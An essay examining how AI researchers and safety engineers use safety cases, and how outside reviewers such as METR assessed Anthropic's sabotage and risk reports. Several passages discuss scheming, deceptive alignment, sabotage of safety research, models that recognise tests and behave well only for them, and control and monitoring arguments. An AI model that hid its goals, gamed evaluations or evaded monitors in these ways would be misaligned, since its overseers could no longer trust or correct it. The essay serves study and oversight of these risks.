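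Oskrochi and colleagues want a central database of manufacturers' reports, preferably public, and a way for hospitals to share their own assessments of the same product. NHS England also asked in its consultation how to apply the standards where several organisations use similar technology. Sharing would save a lot of repeated work on hazards that are the same everywhere. It would also make it easier to copy another hospital's answers, so a shared assessment would need to mark which entries each hospital must check for itself. For a system that relays pump alarms to nurses' handsets, hospitals could share a list of the ways a message can get lost, but each would still have to check whether the handsets have a signal in its side rooms.

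## How AI researchers and safety engineers use the term differently

AI researchers and safety engineers may mean different things by "safety case", whereas a hospital and its software supplier share one meaning under the NHS standards. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compared recent proposals for AI safety cases with established engineering practice and concluded that the researchers had adopted the term without much of the method. Engineers begin the argument while they are designing a system, use it to improve the design, and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. AI researchers, on this account, mostly try to justify releasing a model that already exists.

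All three authors work at the University of York, where GSN was developed, so their criticisms are worth checking against the papers they criticise. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes a broader version of the same criticism, that new safety practices for frontier AI often fit badly with established risk management.

### The main proposals for AI safety cases

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, set out a framework that later work builds on. They define a safety case as a rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. They sort the possible arguments into four types, and compare the AI to a robber who might steal a diamond:

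- Inability: the AI is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. The robber is an infant.
- Control: monitoring and other restrictions prevent the AI from causing one. The robber is in jail.
- Trustworthiness: the AI could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as its developers intend. The robber does not steal.
- Deference: a credible AI adviser judges that the system is safe. The head of the security service says the diamond is secure.

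For an inability argument, a red team (people acting as attackers) lists ways to cause a catastrophe with the model, then designs safer "proxy tasks" that the model should be able to do if it could carry out those plans. For bioweapons, one such task is answering more than half of a set of relevant questions correctly. The developer trains the model on examples of the tasks to bring out any hidden ability. If the model still fails, the developer argues that it would fail at the real plans too. This argument works only if the training would have revealed the ability, the red team is roughly as inventive as real attackers, and the model does not become more capable after release.

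Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down the list as models improved. By 2025, Clymer had pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic both described their best models as close to giving meaningful help with chemical and biological weapons. That makes an inability argument about those dangers hard to make.

Other researchers have worked out parts of such arguments, usually for one danger at a time:

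- In 2024, Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, named after one of the levels in its safety policy. It described them as sketches of an argument's structure, and expected that a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages.
- In the same year, Apollo Research and others outlined how tests could support a claim that a model will not cause harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.
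- In November 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Centre for the Governance of AI published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* introduces it.
- In 2025, AISI and Redwood Research sketched a control argument for a model that works inside a company and might leak sensitive data.
- Later that year, AISI sketched an argument that relies on training AI systems through debate, and another group published an example safety case for safeguards against misuse.

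*Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, is mainly about how companies and regulators would use the document. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety*, suggest that a company could use a safety case to check whether a model meets the company's own published commitments. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how Pfau's team at AISI breaks a broad safety claim into smaller problems that researchers can work on in parallel. The team uses the resulting tree of claims as a research plan, and there may be no system to approve yet.

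### Whether the argument starts before the model exists

Feakins and colleagues use the example of an aircraft engine to explain their main criticism. Engineers test how a bird strike affects the engine, but the engine is safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and the test is one step among many. An AI developer who only tests a finished model has skipped most of those steps, even if the tests find nothing wrong.

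Their own example has branches for the whole life of the system. In outline, it looks like this:

```
GOAL: The AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact
 |
 +-- HAZARDOUS EVENT: the model helps people make chemical,
 |   biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
 |     +-- Controls during development
 |     +-- Controls at deployment
 |     +-- Controls after deployment
 |
 +-- HAZARDOUS EVENT: the model behaves well in tests
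     while pursuing other goals ("deceptive alignment")
       +-- Controls during development
       +-- Controls at deployment
       +-- Controls after deployment
```

For weapons, the analysis starts with the training data, where the model learns about them. The developer cannot remove every relevant passage from so much text, so it also uses people's ratings of the model's answers to train it to refuse dangerous requests. Some requests will still get through, so the developer might also train the model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. Somebody then has to accept the remaining risk. A developer who begins the safety case after training can still add the later protections, but has missed the easiest time to change the data. The evidence in this example comes from published research on various models, so it illustrates how such an argument is structured but does not show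 that any particular model is safe.

The criticism fits Clymer and colleagues fairly well. They "specifically focus on deployment decisions" and say only that others could adapt the framework to decisions about training. But they do cover the period after release. They want independent auditors to keep checking whether the safety case still holds, and regulators to withdraw approval immediately if it does not, for example because users have found a new jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards).

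Feakins and colleagues' objection applies much less to Buhl and colleagues, who use deployment as their main example but also describe the safety case as a living document. They say the developer should sketch the argument during design, use the sketch to choose safeguards such as data filtering, and keep the evidence as it appears. If the safety case includes an estimate of how often the model refuses harmful requests, the developer should measure the real rate after release and update the case. A safety engineer would recognise all of these practices. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge the passage but call it brief, so their objection is about emphasis.

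Hilton's group also says more about development than the criticism suggests. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, describes engineers consulting a safety case, which evolves during development, as they decide whether to train a model to refuse requests about robbing a bank. Later, a team responding to a jailbreak on social media could use the case to judge whether the existing safeguards are enough.

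Feakins and colleagues object to the proposal by Hilton's group to divide the argument into parts such as a "pretraining safety case", which they think breaks up a connected process. But safety engineers also divide their cases, as in Kelly's modular method. A stronger objection is that Hilton's group implies that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. The Nimrod and Cambrian investigations found organisational as well as engineering failures, and such failures seem no less important when a system is more capable. AISI itself has written elsewhere that AI safety cases should cover more than the technical system.

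AI developers also have good reasons not to simply copy aircraft engineers. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that engineers specify what a conventional system should do and then build it, whereas developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover afterwards what it can do. There is often no agreed right answer to test against, so developers compare the model with whatever people used before. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may also find that the supplier has changed it without notice. Tests on the finished model therefore have to support more of the argument than they would in aviation. For the same reasons, it is riskier to stop revising the argument at release.

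### Missing arguments, fixed rules and risk cases

Claim C2.2 of the hacking template is that the AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. Feakins and colleagues object that the template supports this claim with evidence but gives no argument connecting the two.

Part of this is a difference in notation. The template uses Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), in which an "argument" is the reason a piece of evidence supports a claim. In GSN, the argument is the whole hierarchy of claims, with evidence directly under the lowest ones, as in the infusion pump's tree and Feakins and colleagues' own diagram.

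C2.2 is such a strong claim that readers need the missing step between the test score and the claim. A model that fails every hacking task may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but fail because the testers gave it poor instructions or because it deliberately underperformed. A regulator who sees only the claim and the test score can't tell which. Engineering methods can help to expose such gaps. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied one such method, Assurance 2.0, to the same template to see what doubts would remain.

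Feakins and colleagues also criticise the suggestion by Clymer and colleagues that regulators turn safety cases into "hard standards". They think this defeats the purpose of safety cases, which let each developer make an argument suited to its own system. The summary by Clymer and colleagues does read that way, but in the detailed version they propose turning guidelines for assessing safety cases into fixed requirements, while still judging each case as a whole. Their example is a rule that a company must secure a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) if the model can survive and copy itself on the internet. The reasoning is that a model is probably safe if it cannot copy itself, or if the company secures its weights and monitors it well. They want regulators to publish that reasoning with the rule, so that people can see when the rule no longer makes sense.

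The objection applies better to Buhl and colleagues, who suggest that regulators could gradually replace safety cases with precise rules for systems that are no longer at the frontier. Even this would be familiar to engineers, since railways and carmakers combine safety cases with detailed standards. Feakins and colleagues would also like industry standards for particular AI hazards. They seem to disagree with the AI researchers mainly about how soon anyone will know enough to write good standards.

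Clymer and colleagues use "risk case" to mean a separate argument, made by independent experts, that an AI system is dangerous. The regulator would read it alongside the safety case and, in effect, put the AI on trial. They want regulators to fund the experts, so that at least as much effort goes into the case against the system as into the case for it. As a model they suggest the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, which hold formal votes and often let the public take part. Feakins and colleagues criticise the idea of risk cases, noting that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected it and that it was meant to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. But the ministry rejected Haddon-Cave's proposal to rename the safety case, so its decision is no evidence against what Clymer and colleagues propose.

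The proposal would also address Leveson's objection more directly than most of the engineers' replies do, because the second team does not start from the first team's claims. Clymer and colleagues give the proposal only a few paragraphs, as Feakins and colleagues say, and do not explain how outsiders would get enough access to a company's model to argue against it.

In 2025 Bowen and colleagues argued that AI companies should test their models both with and without safeguards and report both results. They wrote that under British defence standards from 1997, safety evaluations "only need to confirm a single compelling safety case", after which testing can stop. Feakins and colleagues call this a straw man, and they are right about current practice, since the Ministry of Defence expects the search for counter-evidence to continue throughout the system's life. The ministry's preference for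 a single safety case concerns the number of documents, not when testing ends.

It is weaker as a rebuttal of what Bowen's group wrote about 1997, because the defence guidance they cite dates from 2024. Bowen's group also makes a point that holds despite the mistake. A company that can show that its safeguards work has a sufficient argument for release, and may see no need to tell readers what the model could do without them. An outside researcher, or a government worried that somebody might steal the model, would want to know that.

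### Greenblatt and Clymer on writing safety cases

AI researchers also disagree among themselves about whether safety cases are worth writing. A small 2025 collection of emails and published remarks includes contributions from Clymer and Ryan Greenblatt. It covers only a few people's opinions, but they have thought about the question longer than most.

Greenblatt thinks that writing a safety case would harm researchers' judgement, because they would have to argue that a model is safe. He would rather they collected evidence of danger that other people can understand. He worries about tests that would go into a safety case if the results were good but would change nobody's actions if they were bad. He also doubts that companies could make strong safety cases within about four years, because they would need much better security and much better protection against scheming. He does not expect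 them to stop work if they fail.

Clymer reports the opposite effect on his own thinking. Working on safety cases made him notice failures that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen in use. As a hypothetical example, if a model turned hostile in one conversation in a million, a test of 10,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of catching it, but a service with 10 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily. Clymer imagines that one hostile copy of the model might persuade the others. This led him to think that developers should use a mixture of models unlikely to share the same fault, an idea he says few people are considering.

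Both effects could be real. Clymer was working out what a good argument would need, with no product waiting for approval, so finding a gap was useful. An employee whose company has announced a release date would welcome the same gap much less. Clymer's account is therefore evidence that safety cases can help researchers think, but it is weak evidence of what happens when the author's employer wants a particular answer.

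Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt is really criticising the AI researchers' version of the safety case, because an engineering safety case is supposed to gather evidence about risk throughout development. This answers only part of Greenblatt's objection, since Leveson made the same complaint about conventional safety cases.

In practice, Greenblatt and Clymer both recommend for now that companies concentrate on reporting the risks they find. Clymer thinks companies could already write comprehensive safety cases, but that publishing them is more work than it is worth. He advises people in the United States to say "risk assessment" instead, because Americans associate safety cases with slow reviews, hundreds of pages and European regulation. Another expert in the collection, who is not named, disagreed with the focus on reporting risks, arguing that because developers want to release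 their models, they should have to explain why that is safe enough.

### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure that would include both kinds of argument. BIG stands for balanced (weighing safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness), integrated (connecting technical claims to social and ethical ones) and grounded (keeping to established safety practice). The intended readers include regulators, engineers, lawyers, managers, pilots, clinicians and the general public.

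The structure has four linked parts. The table shows what each part might cover if a supplier used a general-purpose language model to build an assistant that suggests infusion pump settings to nurses.

| Part | What it argues | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The people affected can accept the balance between safety and other values | Patients accept that the assistant reads their records in order to catch wrong doses |
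| System safety | The whole system, including its users, controls the dangers | A nurse confirms every setting, and the pump rejects extreme ones |
| Purpose-specific model | A model trained for one task does it safely enough | A separate model that reads drug labels has learned every label the hospital uses |
| General-purpose model | Tests and safeguards keep dangerous capabilities under control | The language model will not help a user to make a weapon |

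Most of the AI researchers' proposals belong in the last row. The York group calls this "upstream" safety, as opposed to the "downstream" safety of a system in a particular use. The distinction is useful for handover because different organisations control the two parts. The language model's developer could have an excellent argument about weapons, but the hospital couldn't use it to judge whether the assistant confuses milligrams with micrograms. The hospital also needs a downstream argument, and conditions of use that connect the two arguments.

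Habli and colleagues also argue that a general-purpose model can't cause harm by itself. A bioweapon, for instance, requires somebody with the intention and resources to make it. They conclude that people should separate what the model can do from the setting in which it does harm. This is sensible for the hospital assistant but less helpful when a company releases a model to millions of strangers, or when a thief copies the weights, because no downstream organisation can then write the rest of the argument. AI researchers therefore have reason to assume the worst about the setting and concentrate on the model.

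The BIG argument is also a common structure that one side designed. Three of its four parts build on York's own earlier patterns, and for the general-purpose model it refers to the AI researchers' preliminary sketches. Its examples show how the parts connect, but only a trial with readers from several of the intended groups would show whether they can use it.

### Different words and different decisions

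Some of the disagreement would disappear if people translated each other's terms.

| AI researchers' term | Nearest engineering term | What remains after translation |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model: a way in which AI could cause a catastrophe | Hazardous event | Little, except that engineers also include smaller harms |
| Capability level that triggers extra safeguards | Safety integrity level | An integrity level says how reliable a protection must be, and a capability level says when a company needs one |
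| "National security safety case" | Security case | Little, though security cases have to allow for an intelligent attacker |
| Macrosystem: the models, software and staff that a developer deploys | System | Engineers also include the hospital, vehicle or other setting |

The two fields also differ in the size of harm they consider, which would change a decision even if everyone used the same words. Clymer and colleagues deliberately restrict their safety cases to catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. An AI hospital assistant that occasionally kills one patient could pass their test, but no medical safety engineer would accept it without further argument.

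Even among AI researchers, examples of acceptable risk differ widely. Clymer and colleagues mention a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during the period for which a system has approval. Buhl and colleagues use a limit of one in 10 million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If the approval lasts a year, the first limit is 10,000 times as high as the second. A model with an estimated risk of one in 100,000 per year would then meet the first limit but exceed the second by a factor of 100. Both limits are only illustrations, but two regulators who adopted them could read the same safety case and make opposite decisions.

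The largest practical difference is what happens when nobody can make a convincing argument that a system is safe. Buhl and colleagues assume a system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise, so a failed safety case should stop the release. Greenblatt expects companies to go ahead anyway, and wants readers to have the best available evidence when they do. A company that has promised a safety case must delay the model if it can't write a good one, whereas a company that has promised only to report the risks can publish an alarming report and release the model without delay.

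## AI developers' risk reports and their outside readers

Since October 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has voluntarily published several risk reports, which set out the dangers its models pose and its reasons for thinking them large or small. It has also shown fuller versions of some reports to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Whether or not a risk report counts as a safety case, its readers are in much the same position as a hospital reading a supplier's file, because the developer knows far more than they do and decides how much to show them.

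METR has published reviews of three of these arguments. Each time it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but its opinion of the reasoning got worse.

### What each reader may see

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since 8 July 2026, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. At least 200 employees receive the complete text, and other staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version. Anthropic may remove more from the public version, for reasons that include legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason for it.

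Before July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to read the full text. Fewer employees can now compare it with the public version, even though the policy relies on them to object if the public version would mislead people.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions. "Highly capable" roughly means that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or has helped to double the pace of AI progress. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can request a review even when these conditions aren't met. The Trust gained this power in April 2026, according to the change log on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026).

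Anthropic chooses the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval. Reviewers must know how tests of AI models can mislead, and they may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also rules out teams whose success depends entirely on continued work with companies like it. It calls the practice an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

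Several reviewers may divide a report between them, as long as at least one reads each part. This lets a biologist read about biological weapons and a software engineer read about sabotage. But the reviewers could then miss a conflict between parts, like the one between the invented hospital's fire doors and its pump alarms.

AISI describes a safety case as having a writer, a critical reviewer and a decision-maker. Anthropic's procedure has all three, but its decision-makers may act before the outside review is finished. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report and decide what to do about the model after seeing internal criticism and any outside comments received by then. The formal outside review starts around the time the report goes to the board, and reviewers have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the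 board considers the report.

Laws give some officials a right to information as well:

| Rule | What officials receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally; reports of serious incidents | The company's safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of its risk assessments |
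| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | The company's safety framework |
| The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI | A model report justifying the release, normally without redactions | A summary, where people need one to assess or reduce the risk |

SB 53 allows companies to redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security or public safety. Companies must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. California exempts the summaries about internal use from its public records law, so journalists cannot use that law to get them from the state. Companies that sign the voluntary European code send their model reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

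Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate documents, partly because the law uses specific thresholds to define catastrophic risk and the company's own policy does not. A California official and an outside reviewer may therefore read different accounts of the same model.

### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic wrote its first risk report as practice, before its policy required one. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, announced on 28 October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions that go against their developers' intentions.

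The report concentrated on Claude Opus 4 and also covered its successor, Opus 4.1. It went through nine ways in which such a model could prepare the ground for a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. Three general claims supported the conclusion for all nine:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks.
- When it takes on complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
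- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and METR each reviewed the full text. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the team's review. Anthropic (2025) asked both groups to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Both accepted Anthropic's estimate of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

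METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the non-public material METR saw, including a draft of the internal review, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. Anthropic also answered questions in writing and in calls with its staff.

METR's most productive request was for Anthropic to confirm or deny each item on a list of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. Several concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, innocent-looking reasoning becomes weaker evidence that the model has none. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it further, found that the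 pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

Nobody could have found this error by reading the report carefully, because the relevant facts were in the company's training records. Lloyd's Register Rail had been in a similar position with the Cambrian signalling software. It asked a good question but accepted a plausible document in reply, whereas METR asked what the reply it received was based on.

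METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic let it contact staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview is weak reassurance. The public cannot read the checklist answers.

### Four tests for a redaction

METR judged the redactions by four criteria, which Anthropic's policy now also sets for outside reviewers:

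1. Scope: what kind of material did the company remove, and how much?
2. Justification: are the reasons it gave in public the right ones?
3. Balance: does the company's interest in secrecy outweigh society's interest in knowing?
4. Materiality: do any of the removed passages bear on a point where the reviewer disagrees with the company?

In the pilot, Anthropic redacted relatively little from the public text, mostly technical details of how it trains models and filters their data. METR agreed that this information was commercially sensitive or could be misused. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, so readers could trust that nothing else had been removed.

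METR asked Anthropic to summarise one group of redacted facts, which showed that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model and that Opus 4.1 was not very different from Opus 4. The public version now says that METR saw an estimate of how much the effective computing power used in training had grown, along with some details about the later model. METR considered these the only redactions that mattered to its assessment, and thought Anthropic was right to make them. Because METR could not check the estimate directly, it had to rely partly on Anthropic's word, and the public must in turn rely on METR's account of the redacted facts.

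### The same conclusion for different reasons

METR fully agreed that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, but only "mostly" agreed with the other two claims. It objected that Anthropic had not specified which tasks counted as complex. Keeping quiet about a bad goal might be simple for a model, in which case evidence about complex tasks would not rule it out. This also weakened the claim about dangerous goals, which relied on tests of the model's behaviour. A model that recognised a test without mentioning it could behave well just for the test.

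METR still accepted the conclusion, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. These are reasonable grounds, but the first stops applying as models improve. A reader who saw only that METR agreed about the level of risk would not know that part of the argument might fail for the next model.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic's revisions reduced these to three and nine, although METR had also added some new ones. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both reviews but did not accept every concern, and thought that more time and discussion could have settled some disagreements. They published without waiting for a consensus on difficult questions because they considered the subject too timely to delay.

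Publishing with objections unresolved was probably the right decision. Most of the evidence dated from before 20 August, more than two months before publication, and Anthropic had already released newer models. Readers could also see objections that a negotiated text would have removed.

### Five redactions and two dozen questions

Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold at which its policy then required one. It admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective, and it had promised reports on all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

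The public did not necessarily read Anthropic's report for its main argument. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) led with tests in which the models had knowingly helped, in small ways, with efforts towards chemical weapons. It explained further down that the report mostly assessed what models might do without a malicious person directing them. Readers worried about criminals will naturally look for evidence of misuse first, even in a report mainly about a different danger.

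METR began its official review on 11 February and found five redactions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that disclosing the redacted passages would have some downside for Anthropic without much improving public understanding of the risk. It had small reservations about two of the redactions. Anthropic had labelled one a matter of public safety when it also concerned the company's own security, and METR thought part of the other could be made public with little downside.

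However, much of what METR learned was in neither version of the report. It asked for clarification on more than two dozen points, and Anthropic answered privately. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have included these answers, so the four tests covered only text that Anthropic had removed from the report. A company could leave an awkward fact out of the draft and still pass all four.

The answers changed METR's opinion in both directions. Anthropic had scanned its training exercises to see whether they rewarded models for seeking power. METR rated its doubts about the scan a significant issue until it learned more about the results and the staff who had checked them. The scan had failed on 4% of the exercises, but people had given those a basic check too, and METR downgraded the issue to minor.

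In another answer, Anthropic disclosed that one experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable of covert side tasks than the report stated. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

METR marked some objections as "resolved by private correspondence". The label is honest, but the public cannot see the answers, so a later reviewer would have to ask the same questions again.

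METR still held its main objections after the correspondence. It thought Opus 4.6 might recognise tests as artificial, and that Anthropic had not investigated how often this happened or how it changed the model's behaviour. It also found very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. METR recorded its agreement as "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. In the pilot, it had at least mostly agreed with every claim.

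METR nevertheless agreed that the overall risk was very low, partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was useful to readers of the review in March, but it did not exist in February when Anthropic decided to release the model, so METR's agreement does not show that the argument available then was good enough.

### Two versions of a review

Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR then reviewed the new text. The second review left out two significant and six minor issues from the first. One of the significant issues was METR's objection that Anthropic's central argument dealt mainly with bad goals arising from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although such goals could also arise at other stages of training.

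METR (2026) published both reviews and recommended the first because it covers the report as METR originally received it. This practice is worth copying. If METR had published only its second review, readers would have seen Anthropic's reasoning after an outsider had helped repair it, and could not have told how well the company reasons alone.

Anthropic could also have vetoed publication altogether. It did not, and METR only had to reword one minor point that revealed too much about how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if it had never been published. METR wants future companies to have a say only over confidential details. In the policy it adopted in July, Anthropic promises reviewers roughly this, including the freedom to criticise how the company behaved during the review.

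### What a survey of 16 employees could show

METR then examined the part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) that dealt with automated research. If AI could do the work of large research teams, dangerous technologies might advance faster than governments or companies could respond. The full report covered several dangers and all models up to Opus 4.6.

In outline, Anthropic's argument and METR's objections to it looked like this:

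```
CONCLUSION: The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low
 |
 +-- Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in important fields
 |     |
 |     +-- AI research would show early signs of this before other fields
 |     |     METR: probably true, but it needs an argument
 |     |
 |     +-- Opus 4.6 could not easily replace a junior AI researcher
 |           Main evidence: a survey of 16 employees
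 |           METR: weak evidence
 |
 +-- If it cannot fully automate research, the risk is low for now
       METR: uncertain, since partial automation could also be dangerous
```

Anthropic relied on a survey because its models had already mastered most of the company's tests. It asked respondents whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around the model. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults with how the company had asked this question.

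The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, which is not very low. The survey's title and the wording around the question also suggested that the survey was meant to rule out the danger.

Sixteen people are also a small sample. Suppose that one in ten of the staff believed Opus 4.6 could do the job. The probability that a random sample of 16 would include none of them is:

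```
0.9^16 ≈ 0.19
```

Nearly one such survey in five would therefore find no believers at all.

The published result was that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, but five had initially given a different answer. Anthropic contacted only those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that a personal message might pressure people to change their answers, though the summaries it saw showed no sign of strong pressure.

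In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR wrote that all five respondents had changed their answers to negative ones, relying on Anthropic's summary. A few weeks later, after Anthropic gave it the list of questions and details of the follow-up, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was 15 negative answers and one missing. An outside reviewer who sees only summaries can repeat an error and make it more credible.

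METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated an important field of research. Eaton's rule that a regulator may not repair an inadequate argument would have led to a different outcome. METR was not deciding whether to approve anything, so it could tell readers both that the conclusion was right and that Anthropic had not shown it.

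METR did not investigate whether AI research gives early warning for other fields, because it lacked expertise in biology and similar subjects. It also did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, perhaps for the same reason. The review took from 6 March to 27 April. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which neither the report's argument nor the review applied.

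| | Pilot on Opus 4 and 4.1 | Report on Opus 4.6 | Section on automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the conclusion | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed |
| METR on the argument | Mostly adequate, with doubts about two of the three main claims | Several weak claims; uncertain about one of the four main ones | Inadequate to establish the conclusion |
| METR on the redactions | Reasonable | Reasonable, with small reservations | None to judge, but much of the evidence was private |
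| Anthropic's control over the review | Checked it for confidential details; changed nothing | Could veto it; METR reworded one point | Could veto it; changed nothing |

The decline in the second row may mean that arguments for low risk are getting harder to make as models improve, which Anthropic had said about its own threshold. It may also have happened because METR had more practice at finding weaknesses, or because the section chosen for the third review was particularly weak.

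### The August 2026 report

In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised to show the redacted text to some outside reviewers and ask them about the redactions. It then published its next regular risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The trust had not asked for an outside review of that report.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a serious correction in the report. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. When Anthropic discovered this, it used a model to search the transcripts, and staff read the most suspicious ones that did not come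 from its own teams or from deliberate safety testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic thought discovering the gap made it more likely that it had missed other similar problems.

The February report had not considered these platforms. Anthropic now says its models posed a low risk in February, though at the time it called the risk very low. Checking the February argument step by step would not have revealed the gap, as Leveson's objection predicts. The redaction tests could not have revealed it either, because Anthropic had redacted nothing about the platforms. An outside reviewer might have found it by asking for a list of every route to the models and the filters on each.

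Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned behaviour from very low to low. It thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of very low, but recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. A reader who compares only the ratings might conclude that the models had become more dangerous, when the main change was in the company's confidence in its own judgement.

Reports are even harder to compare when the thresholds change. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who want to make them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The company says its models may meet the old description but do not meet the new one.

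### A review by one of the company's own models

The August report included a review of its misalignment section, written by an instance of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented anything, or omitted or redacted too much. The review took 24 minutes. It first acknowledged a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models, and then called the section candid and largely faithful.

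It also contained three criticisms:

- One passage was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A safeguard meant to keep certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the models' behaviour, although it could have published a less specific account.

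Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without addressing the first two in greater detail, which it said it would have done with more time.

The review's praise is weak evidence because a flaw shared by Claude models could also affect the reviewer. Its criticisms are stronger evidence because anyone with access to the records can check them and they went against the publisher's interests. But nobody outside Anthropic has publicly assessed the redacted incident. An outside reviewer could have applied the tests of balance and materiality to it and told the public whether the incident changed the conclusion.

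### Readers without special access

People also review these reports without being asked. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) went through the 186 pages published in August and thought better of Anthropic for disclosing so much information it could have withheld. He found many of the claims hard to evaluate from outside and urged the trust to request a review next time.

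Anthropic argues that it has examined eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and that these are enough to judge the overall risk. His best objection, which required no private evidence, was that the company had prepared specifically for those eight, so its success with them is weak evidence of how it would handle one it had not foreseen. Testing that would require someone else to choose the dangers. The contractor platforms support his point, although they concerned weapons rather than misalignment.

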